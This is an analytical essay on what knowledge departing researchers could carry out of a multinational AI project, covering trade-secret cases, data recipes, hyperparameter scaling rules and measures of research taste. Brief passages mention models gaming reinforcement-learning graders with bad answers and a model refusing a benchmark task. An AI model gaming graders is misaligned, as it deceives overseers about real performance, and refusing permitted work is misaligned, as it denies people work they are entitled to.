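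They might not even be breaking the law. In the United States, a trade secret must be valuable because it is not generally known, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, concludes that frontier weights and their training methods easily qualify, but that it is less clear whether a model's outputs through a public interface do. A joint project could reduce this uncertainty by stating in its founding agreement that saved outputs belong to the project and stay on its servers.

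### Code as text and code as design

An engineer can usually explain how the project's code works even if she cannot recite it. She knows how the software divides the model among thousands of chips, how often it saves a copy, which parts exchange data, and which arrangements the team tried and abandoned. She could write all this down in a few dozen pages, even if the code is 50,000 lines long.

Some designs are much shorter than that. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, relies on an operation called attention, which its inventors published in 2017:

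attention = softmax(Q × Kᵀ ÷ √d) × V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the model computes from the text, with one row for each token. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ, which is K with its rows and columns swapped, gives a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a row in K, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax then turns each token's scores into proportions that add up to 1, and the model mixes the rows of V in those proportions. This gives each token information from the other tokens most relevant to it.

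A good programmer who understands the formula can write a simple version in an afternoon. Writing one that runs efficiently on thousands of chips takes much longer, which makes the code itself valuable.

The source code also contains many small corrections that nobody would think of as part of the design. Someone may have added a check after a crash two years ago, or a few lines to get round a fault in one type of network card. If the departing engineers rewrote the software from memory, they would probably reproduce its structure but leave out many of these corrections, then rediscover the need for them as crashes occurred. AI coding tools would speed up the writing but would help less with a fault that occurs only on a particular set of machines and that none of the engineers remembers.

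Engineers have to read and change the code to do their jobs, so a project cannot restrict access to it as tightly as it can for the weights. Even if the project kept every line on its own servers, it would protect only part of what the code contains.

### Ding, Li and the files they were accused of taking

United States v. Linwei Ding shows how much text one employee can copy. Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that prosecutors first cited more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The trade secrets concerned systems used to train models, namely Google's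 AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The department does not mention any theft of model weights.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyer told the jury that he had never used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If that is true, the case provides little evidence of how much the files would have helped someone build such a machine.

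In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August but upheld the others, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He described the theft in his ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

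On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding was appealing when the State Department sanctioned his business network in October 2026, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports five sanctioned entities in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

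According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, so the espionage counts failed. That problem would not arise with a departing national team, because when a member state calls its researchers home, everyone knows which government they are meant to benefit.

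The other prominent case is a civil suit that Elon Musk's AI company xAI filed in August 2025 against a former engineer, Xuechen Li. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful access to computer data and fraud. According to PPC Land, Li joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers and worked on components across all of xAI's technology. The company alleges that Li copied confidential files three days before resigning to take a job at its competitor OpenAI. It also says Li admitted the theft in writing, with a lawyer present, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports.

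If the allegations are true, an engineer with unusually broad knowledge of a company's software still thought the files were worth having. Court cases tend to involve people who took files, because copying a file usually leaves a record that a company can find and show to a court, while remembering a design doesn't. Many more employees may have left with only what they knew, so Ding and Li don't show that files are most of what leaves with employees.

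xAI's separate suit against OpenAI, filed in September 2025, came closer to the question of memory. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026, saying that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI revised its complaint, but Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June because the company had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information, according to Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025).

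One of xAI's complaints was that OpenAI had asked Li about past projects while deciding where Li would fit best. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that Lin called this a routine part of hiring and warned that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they asked candidates about earlier work. A government whose twenty researchers have just come home can ask them the same questions, with much more time than a job interview allows.

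## Data recipes and hyperparameter lore

Many of the questions a government could ask its returning researchers have short answers. One researcher may remember that the project threw away 90% of its web pages, and another that the learning rate peaked at 0.0003. All the details like these that the twenty researchers know might fit on a few pages, though the project may have trained hundreds of models to learn them.

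### What a data recipe contains

Most pretraining text is copied from web pages, so a recipe usually begins with filtering. The filtering for C4, an early web dataset, removed pages in the wrong language, boilerplate such as menus, and near-copies, according to *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025). Newer recipes often use a classifier, a small program that learns from examples to tell good pages from bad and then scores the whole collection.

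The hard part is choosing the examples. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes how the developers of DCLM, a widely used open dataset, tried one set of examples after another. The best set combined posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply with a collection of instructions and answers. Using this set, a very simple classifier beat several more complex methods, including asking a language model to score the pages. The developers needed a series of experiments to learn this, but an engineer can pass it on in one sentence.

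Deduplication removes repeated copies of the same text, which would otherwise take up training time. The idea is simple, but comparing trillions of tokens takes special software. However, *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier research found a model can go through the same data up to four times with almost no loss of quality.

Chen and colleagues mainly study the mixture, meaning how much of each kind of text to include. They developed their method for Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory. They train very small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts a model's scores from the proportions, and then solve for the proportions with the best predicted score. For m kinds of data the method takes 3 × (m + 1) small models, or 195 for the 64 kinds in their largest test. Developers constantly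 add and revise datasets, so they have to repeat much of this work. Chen and colleagues needed 74 per cent fewer small models when they kept the proportions that a change did not affect.

They also found that models with 15 million weights or more ranked data mixtures in nearly the same order as a model with a billion weights did. Models with 1 million weights, the size an earlier method had recommended, were much less reliable. A departing engineer who remembers only this result could save her new laboratory from running a misleading set of experiments.

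The order of the data matters too. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages. Training starts with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, continues with 100 billion tokens of the best pages, along with maths, code and practice questions, and ends with 50 or 100 billion tokens that include many long documents. The middle stage also contains instructions and written-out reasoning, which prepare the model for post-training.

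Post-training needs data that hardly exists on the web. Olmo 3's developers used synthetic examples with long chains of reasoning, pairs of better and worse answers, and hard problems for reinforcement learning in maths, coding, following instructions and general chat. The returning researchers would remember how the project generated such problems, how hard they had to be, and how models had got high scores from the graders with bad answers. This knowledge may be worth more than the problems themselves, which soon become too easy as models improve.

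### What a better recipe is worth

The choice of training data alone can make a large difference to how much computing power a model needs. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports a controlled comparison of more than 500 models, with computing power held equal across different selections of web pages. For their own selection, the researchers ranked pages by similarity to practice questions from standard tests and, by default, kept the top tenth. To reach a given score, a model needed 2.1 times as much computing power with DCLM's selection as with theirs, and 4.7 times as much with unfiltered pages.

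The selected pages resembled the test questions, which probably explains some of this gain. But the method matched or beat the alternatives even when the researchers selected pages using 39 other tests.

For the five-state project, 2.1 matters more than 4.7. Anyone can download DCLM, so the recipe the departing researchers remember is valuable only to the extent that it beats the best published one. If that advantage were also 2.1, a team using the remembered recipe with a tenth of the project's computing power would do as well as a team using the best published one with a fifth.

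The proportions of datasets in a training mixture matter even when the pages stay the same. Chen and colleagues trained models with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Their best mixture matched the final performance of a mixture weighted by dataset size in a third as many steps.

*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether better data raises the level a model can eventually reach or only gets it there sooner. It concludes that if the ordinary training data already matches what the developers want the model to do, careful selection only reduces the amount of data needed. A rich laboratory could then make up for a poor recipe by training for longer, but a departing state with few chips could not. If the data and the goal differ, as when a state wants a model for a language that is rare on the web, a good recipe can also raise the final level. Developers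 can estimate in advance whether it will by checking whether a model trained on unselected data has a different loss on the target material than on its training data.

### The recipe and the dataset

The 64 proportions, each given to a tenth of a per cent, contain about 640 bits. A researcher could learn them in under six minutes at the two bits per second that Landauer measured. At four bytes each, 5.9 trillion tokens take up about 24 terabytes, twelve times the size of the trillion-weight model in the previous section.

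| Step | What a researcher can remember | What stays on the project's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Which pages served as good examples, and what share to keep | The classifier and its scores for billions of pages |
| Deduplication | How similar two pages must be to count as copies | Software that works on trillions of tokens |
| Mixture | The main proportions | The results of the small trial models |
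| Ordering | Which material to save for last | The dataset for each stage |
| Synthetic data | How the project wrote its prompts and checked the answers | The generated text |
| Reinforcement learning tasks | What made a task useful, and how models cheated | The tasks and their graders |

The team could download most web pages again, although it would lose anything the project had licensed from publishers. Rebuilding the pipeline would take longer. A remembered proportion such as 12 per cent science is also of little use without the classifier used to label pages as science, because a different classifier would put different pages in that category and the best proportion might change.

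The right amount of filtering depends on the size of the training run. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations does best with the top 3 per cent of pages, and one of 10²³ with the top 30 per cent, because larger runs need more variety. If the share grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in operations, a team that goes from 10²³ operations to 10²² should keep about 14 per cent. Researchers who remembered only the project's 30 per cent would keep too many poor pages.

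### Why nobody searches for settings at full scale

A set of hyperparameters is even smaller than a data recipe, and finding a good one by trial and error would take even more computing. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) drew its small trial runs from a grid of 35 combinations, made up of five learning rates and seven batch sizes. Pretraining the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips. Trying all 35 combinations at that size on the same chips would have taken about four and a half years.

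Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A trial with 1/32 of the weights and 1/32 of the data therefore uses about a thousandth of the full run's compute. Twenty such trials add about 2 per cent to the total, but they are useful only if their results carry over to the full-size model.

By default, settings tuned on a small model often don't carry over to a larger one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that in a simple network for classifying images, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten as the width (how many numbers a layer uses to represent its input) grew from 256 to 8,192. The small network's best learning rate gave very bad results in the largest one or made training fail.

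### Settings that carry over

*Tensor Programs V* also contains a remedy called maximal update parametrization (µP). Its rules adjust each layer's learning rate and starting weights to the model's width, so that training changes the layer's outputs by about the same amount at any width.

Each output of a hidden layer, meaning one between the model's input and output layers, is a sum with one term for each of the n inputs:

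y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an update method that moves every weight by about η per step, however steep or shallow the slope of the loss. µP assumes that these small moves line up with the inputs, so that their effects on y add up instead of cancelling out. One step then changes y by about n × η times the typical size of an input, and a layer twice as wide changes twice as much. To cancel this effect, the learning rate has to fall in proportion to width:

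η = η₀ × n₀ ÷ n

Here η₀ is the best learning rate for a small model of width n₀. If η₀ is 0.01 at width 256, the rule gives 0.01 × 256 ÷ 8,192, or about 0.0003, at width 8,192. µP also reduces the starting weights of the output layer and divides attention scores by d instead of the usual √d.

µP's inventors tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the search used only 7 per cent as much compute as the pretraining. But they warned that the settings might not carry over to different data, and that µP does not cover safeguards against overfitting, such as weight decay. *u-μP* (2024), which describes a later variant, reports that the best learning rate is most stable when only the width changes and least stable when the number of layers does.

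µP's popularity is one reason why a project could not keep the general method from its researchers. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, list several openly documented models whose developers used variants of it, and note that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest the same. An engineer who already knows µP needs to remember only η₀ and n₀.

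### Formulas for the learning rate and batch size

Another approach is to train many small models, find the best settings for each and fit a formula to them. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 models, which took nearly a million chip-hours, and summed up the results in two lines:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

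For a model with a billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of 1.1 million tokens. In a test at that size, the predicted settings produced a loss only 0.09 per cent above the best the researchers found by exhaustive search.

A larger batch makes each step less noisy because it averages over more examples. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) explains that the best batch size depends on the amount of data because the noise in each step, relative to the slope, changes mainly as training goes on and much less with the size of the model.

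The returning team can use such a formula to adjust the settings it remembers. With a tenth of the project's computing power, it might use a model and a dataset that are each about 3.2 times smaller. The learning rate should then be 1.6 times as high as the project's, and the batch half as large. An engineer who remembered the exponents could make both corrections in a minute.

She would also have to remember what each formula assumes. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula in which the best learning rate is proportional to N^−0.222 × D^−0.351. With ten times as much data, the best learning rate doubles under Li and colleagues' formula but falls by more than half under Zhou and colleagues' formula. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues let the batch size grow with the data, while Zhou and colleagues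 kept it at 4 million tokens. In a single set of experiments, Ajroldi and colleagues found that the best learning rate rose slightly with more data when they also adjusted the batch size, and fell when they fixed it. Someone who remembered "more data, higher learning rate" but forgot about the batch size would change the learning rate in the wrong direction.

Formulas also become less reliable as the gap between the trials and the real run grows. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, found that the best learning rate for larger runs was higher than a formula based on smaller runs predicted. In one test, they spent 13 per cent of a full run's computing power on trials and used the resulting learning rate. The model then needed 17 per cent more computing power to match one trained with the best setting. When they fitted the formula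 to the size of each step relative to the weights, instead of the learning rate, the extra computing power needed fell to about 1 per cent. This is typical lore, in that it is quick to explain but hard to guess from the project's settings.

An error in the learning rate often affects the loss less than its size suggests. The formula from Ajroldi and colleagues missed the best learning rate for a larger test model by 37 per cent on average, but Li and colleagues found that the loss hardly changes near the best settings.

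Olmo 3's learning rates only partly match the formula from Li and colleagues. For the 32-billion-weight model, the formula gives about 0.0005, close to the 0.0006 the developers used. For the 7-billion-weight model, it gives 0.0014, but they used 0.0003. The developers call it unintuitive that the larger model had the higher rate, and say that its larger batch partly compensates. These differences don't show that the formula is wrong, because Li and colleagues tested it on much smaller models and Olmo 3's settings may not have been the best possible.

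Zhou and colleagues also compared their formula with an extended version of µP. A 4-billion-weight model scored 43.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with the formula's learning rate and 42.2 per cent with µP. A 12-billion-weight model also did better with the formula. So experts still disagree about which method to trust, and a departing engineer who had seen both tried on a frontier model would have valuable knowledge.

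### How engineers began to write the lore down

A large run can suffer a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss that may fade by itself or ruin the model. One cause is attention scores that grow out of control. Zhou and colleagues reproduced this growth by removing QK-Norm, a step that rescales Q and K before the model multiplies them. With QK-Norm in place, the scores stayed stable even without µP. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that training can also become unstable when the learning rate is too low in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. An engineer who responded to every spike by lowering the learning rate could make that problem worse.

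Such rules used to pass between colleagues by word of mouth. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of the engineers who had trained OPT-175B, a model about the size of the original GPT-3. Hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. When the loss diverged, they restarted from an earlier saved copy of the model with a lower learning rate. The logbook shows the engineers guessing and changing their minds, which research papers usually leave out.

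Three years later, Moonshot AI described how it trained Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike. The training software shrank the weights that produce Q and K whenever attention scores rose above a set limit. This automated a job that had needed skilled engineers, as PCR machines did in biology laboratories.

Olmo 3's developers published nearly everything, including the data, the code, the training logs and saved copies of the model from every stage. Ettinger and colleagues say they worked out the recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer and then quickly applied it to the one with 32 billion. The later *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) used mostly the same settings for a model with a different architecture. The new model reached the same loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens. The settings evidently carried over to a new design, but both models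 come from the Olmo family, so the result is little evidence of how well outsiders could use the documents.

Even such thorough documentation has limits. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training, and of reinforcement learning in particular, is less developed, so they had to run each stage several times to find good settings. For one stage they tried four learning rates in parallel, on 256 chips each, for 36 hours. Anyone starting from a different base model would have to search again, and would probably search faster with help from somebody who had done it before.

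### Does writing lore down make it safer?

A written guide is easier to take away than unwritten know-how. A departing engineer could photograph ten pages of advice on loss spikes in a minute, and colleagues at home who had never worked on the project could use them. If the advice were passed on only in conversation, she would take home only what she had heard and understood, and some of that would be wrong. On this view, a joint project concerned about departures should write down as little as possible.

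But a project can control and record who opens a document, which it can't do for advice that people exchange in corridors and during night shifts. An engineer who learned by listening may also have picked up much more than her job required. The pretraining group can keep its settings from the data group by storing its guide in a restricted folder and no longer discussing the settings elsewhere.

The project could go further and put the rules into software. Engineers would enter the model size and the amount of data, and the program would return a learning rate without showing the formula. This would hide a complicated rule better than a simple one. A formula of the type that Li and colleagues fitted has only three unknown constants, which anyone could work out from the program's answers for three well-chosen combinations of model size and data.

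Neither measure would keep the lore from the four pretraining engineers, who helped to write it down.

The remaining members also have reason to want a written guide, because the four who leave may be the only ones who know how to rescue a certain kind of run. A guide that only the pretraining group can open keeps that skill in the project without giving the lore to anyone new. The project has little reason to guard µP or any other public method. It should restrict access to its own corrections to those methods. These corrections are short, easy to list and in most cases useful to few people outside the group.

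### Lore that depends on chips and software

Some hyperparameters depend on the hardware as well as the model. Ajroldi and colleagues note that the best batch size for learning is often too small to use modern chips fully, so developers tend to choose the batch size that runs fastest on their hardware and then adjust the learning rate to fit. A team that returned home to chips with less memory or a slower network would need a different batch size, so the learning rate it remembered would be wrong even for an identical model.

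Keeping a large run going also takes knowledge of particular machines. At their full speed of 1,960 tokens per second each, the chips training Olmo 3's larger model could have processed about 6.9 trillion tokens in the time the main part of pretraining took, but they processed 5.5 trillion. The developers lost roughly a fifth of the capacity to crashes and other engineering problems. Much of what they learned from these problems would be useless on another cluster. Ajroldi and colleagues, whose OpenEuroLLM collaboration spans several European countries, trained on AMD chips, which need different low-level software from the Nvidia chips that the Olmo 3 team used.

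Software conventions can be harder to notice than differences between chips, and one of them causes a problem with µP. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The usual version in PyTorch, a standard library for training models, multiplies each weight by 1 − η × λ, where η is the learning rate and λ is a hyperparameter that sets the strength of the decay. When µP makes the learning rate 32 times smaller for a wider model, the weight decay also becomes 32 times weaker. Kosson and colleagues found that the best learning rate carries over well only if developers raise λ by the same factor, for instance from 0.1 to 3.2, so that η × λ stays constant.

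Several other groups had noticed this but had not fully explained it. Kosson and colleagues traced it to µP's assumption that a step's small changes line up with the inputs, which holds only briefly at the start of training. For the rest of the run, weight decay keeps the changes in models of different widths similar.

If the project's software adjusted λ automatically, the four pretraining engineers might never have needed to know that it required adjusting. At home they would install PyTorch, apply µP exactly as they remembered it and find that their small trials no longer predicted the right learning rate. This is relational tacit knowledge, as with the infrastructure group's automatic replacement of faulty chips.

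A change of optimizer, the method that turns slopes into weight updates, can cause similar trouble. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, a newer alternative to Adam. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports that the best learning rate shifts more with width under Muon than under Adam. But in a test with a small language model, the loss changed so little near the best learning rate that copying the setting from a smaller model still worked almost perfectly. The team could find out within days whether copying would work as well for its own model by training a few small models of different widths on its own machines.

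## Research taste

The team can train a few small models to check whether a remembered setting still works, but somebody has to decide which models to train and when a result is clear enough to act on. Making these decisions well takes research taste. A project can't restrict access to research taste as it would to a file, because it exists only in researchers' heads, and they inevitably take it with them when they leave.

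### Taste, technique and luck

Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, distinguishes taste from technique in the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*. Taste is the ability to pick good problems and good ways to attack them. Technique is skill in carrying out the work, such as a chemist's skill with pipettes. In machine learning, it includes training models, programming and managing software that runs across many machines. An engineer can be excellent at all of these and still choose the wrong experiments.

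Taste is also different from knowing a laboratory's past results. A researcher who rejects an idea because a colleague tried it last spring is relying on memory, and anyone who had heard about the attempt could do the same. Researchers can also pick a winning idea by luck. A fair comparison of two researchers' taste would therefore give them the same information and the same help with coding, and let each make many choices. The one who learned more from each hour of computing would have the better taste.

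### Ten experiments out of a hundred

Suppose a team has 100 ideas for improving a model, 5 of which would work, and can afford to test 10. The number of successes it can expect is:

expected successes = n × s × t

The expected number of successes is n × s × t, where n is the number of experiments, s is the share of ideas that would work, and t is how many times better than chance the team chooses. If a team runs 10 experiments and 5% of ideas would work, choosing at random gives 10 × 0.05 × 1, or 0.5 successes on average. A team that chooses twice as well gets 10 × 0.05 × 2, or one success. A team choosing at random would need 20 experiments to expect one success, so doubling the quality of the choices is worth as much as doubling the computing power.

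The benefit of taste is limited because the list contains only five good ideas. A perfect chooser does 20 times as well as chance with one experiment, but only ten times as well with ten. Taste is therefore especially valuable to a team that can run few experiments, such as the twenty researchers who left the five-state project, but it is unlikely to make up for their lack of chips. If they can run one experiment for every ten that the project runs, and both choose twice as well as chance, they will have one success for every ten of the project's. To match the project's number of successes, they would have to choose a good idea every time.

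One round of ten experiments is not enough to tell who has taste. If each of the better researcher's choices has an independent 10 per cent chance of working, none will work in about 35 per cent of rounds, and someone choosing at random will beat her in about 18 per cent. Even after ten rounds, each with a new list of ideas, she would still be tied or behind roughly one time in ten. A government choosing a returning researcher to run the national laboratory could easily pick one who had just been lucky.

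### How researchers learn it

Researchers have the same difficulty judging themselves. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, notes that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. Olah's exercises are mostly ways to get more feedback sooner, even if it is less reliable. One is to write down ideas, ask a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. Another is to watch what happens when other people try an idea the researcher has already had, since a researcher may have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they test. Olah also suggests interviewing colleagues about how they choose problems.

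These exercises work best among good researchers, and a joint AI project would have plenty of them. A junior researcher from a small state might get more of this feedback there in a month than in a year at home. She would learn taste from her colleagues without opening any restricted documents.

Olah warns that collaborators and advisers are likely to heavily influence people's taste, so the twenty researchers may take home the project's shared prejudices along with its good judgment. Christian Szegedy, one of several researchers whose advice Olah reprints, blames most of his mistakes on listening to mentors he respected, and says most of his best work came from ideas that everyone dismissed at first. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, because researchers who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

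### One ability or several

*TastyBench*, an attempt to measure taste in language models, takes its general definition from Olah and Neel Nanda, another AI researcher, and divides taste into strategic and tactical. Strategic taste is choosing a good problem and noticing which anomalies deserve investigation. Tactical taste is designing experiments that distinguish between possible explanations, and interpreting the results.

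People probably learn tactical taste faster. An engineer who compares two learning rates on a small model may know within a day whether the comparison was informative. A group leader who commits to a new architecture may wait a year for the result, and even then may not know whether a poor result came from the idea or its execution.

Staff also get unequal practice in choosing problems. In a project of 1,000 people, perhaps a few dozen would decide which problems to work on. If none of them came from the departing state, that state would get back people who can run good experiments on a problem somebody else has chosen. A state that expected to leave might therefore care more about having two or three of its people in senior positions than about how many people it sends.

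### Remembering what failed

Suppose the project had already tried 50 of the 100 ideas without success. A departing engineer who remembers those failures can cross them off, leaving 50 ideas, 5 of which would work. If she picks ten of these at random, she will have 10 × 5 ÷ 50, or one success on average. Without using any judgment, she does as well as the researcher who chose twice as well as chance. If she also has taste, the two advantages together probably give less than a fourfold gain, because she would have rejected some of the failed ideas anyway.

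Knowledge of failed experiments is explicit in principle. Someone could list 50 failures on two pages that a reader who had never worked on the project could use. But laboratories seldom publish their failures, because journals prefer positive results and a company has no reason to save its rivals money. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B was unusual in showing what went wrong. The departing team can therefore avoid dead ends that a competent group working from published papers would have to discover for itself.

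A remembered failure can also mislead. The idea may have failed because of a bug, or because the project tested it on too small a model. An engineer who remembers that an idea failed, but not why, might talk her new colleagues out of something that would have worked for them. The Manhattan Project, for example, abandoned Jesse Beams's centrifuge, and anyone who relied on that decision would have given up on a method that later worked.

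The list also loses value as researchers move on to new ideas. General judgment lasts longer because a researcher can apply it to problems that arise after she leaves the project.

### Measuring taste against experts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of research taste by separating the choice of experiments from the coding. They created eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting pretraining data, training language models and modelling human preferences. They keep these tasks secret so that no one can prepare for them, but they published the instructions for a ninth, unused task. In that task, the participant chooses 500 million tokens from about 5 billion in a collection of unfiltered web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text in all nine as well as possible.

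The participant, a person or an AI model, describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, always running on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The participant then proposes another experiment. This repeats until the chip has been in use for 40 hours or 120 hours have passed.

To compare the models with humans, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read up on the relevant field beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. They had at least two experts attempt each task and judged the models against the best attempt.

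They express the result as a ratio:

compute multiplier = expert's chip-hours ÷ model's chip-hours

Both figures are the hours needed to reach the same score. If the best expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The multiplier is similar to t in the example of the 100 ideas, except that it compares the model with an expert instead of with chance.

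Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested, with an average multiplier of 2.3. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it may be only slightly more efficient than the best experts or more than four times as efficient. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but its result hardly changes if the experts' results on that task are also excluded. The comparison was demanding for the models because it compared the average of a model's runs with the best human attempt.

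The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months. Finding a good solution quickly and continuing to improve it may therefore be partly different skills, even within tactical taste.

### What TasteVal leaves out

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, so they did not test strategic taste. They also gave participants a clear score after each experiment, which frontier researchers often lack. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the fall could be due to chance. The comparison was also unfair to the model, because the experts could see their scores.

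The tasks were tiny by frontier standards, and each participant ran one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same chip. Running more experiments at once gives researchers fewer chances to learn from one result before planning the next, so a laboratory with that multiplier would not necessarily manage with half as many chips.

The best experts were better than the models at judging whether a result was meaningful. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the models, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. But an engineer can explain the experts' habit in a sentence, so people may not keep this advantage for long.

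Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty, and it found none with a new component. The experts' submissions had none either, so this result doesn't prove that models lack creativity. The experts combined existing methods in 72 per cent of their submissions, tuned a known recipe in 20 per cent and altered an existing component in 8 per cent. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough time to invent something.

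In another test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and earlier results in the same run. Someone who can predict a result well doesn't need to run the experiment. The newest models' accuracy was about halfway between that of the crudest method, predicting that the score will stay the same, and the limit set by random variation.

### Judging the next step

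Strategic taste is harder to measure because it can take a long time to find out whether someone chose well. Anthropic relied on expert opinion for TASTE, a test of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers chose the better proposal in each pair, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the result 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so experts do share some taste. But the test does not measure how the proposals would have turned out, so a model could score well by reproducing the experts' prejudices.

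For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic used research sessions in which its staff worked with Claude on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

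The wiki page *Anthropic recursive self improvement* gives results for 129 moments that Anthropic chose because the researcher went wrong, which made the researcher easier to beat. A model from November 2025 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and one from April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, a judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The models might be useful for a second opinion, but these figures don't show that they choose better than researchers in general.

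### Research tasks that agents finish alone

Researchers spend much of their day carrying out decisions, and AI companies now delegate a good deal of that work to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) describes how its own researchers use them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 23 per cent of the time in March and 46 per cent in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

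*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Noticing when a run is going wrong is one of the skills that make the four pretraining engineers valuable. If agents can do that well on other organisations' machines, a state without such engineers could buy some of their expertise.

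Agents have taken over less of the decision-making. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) stated that people still decided which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once.

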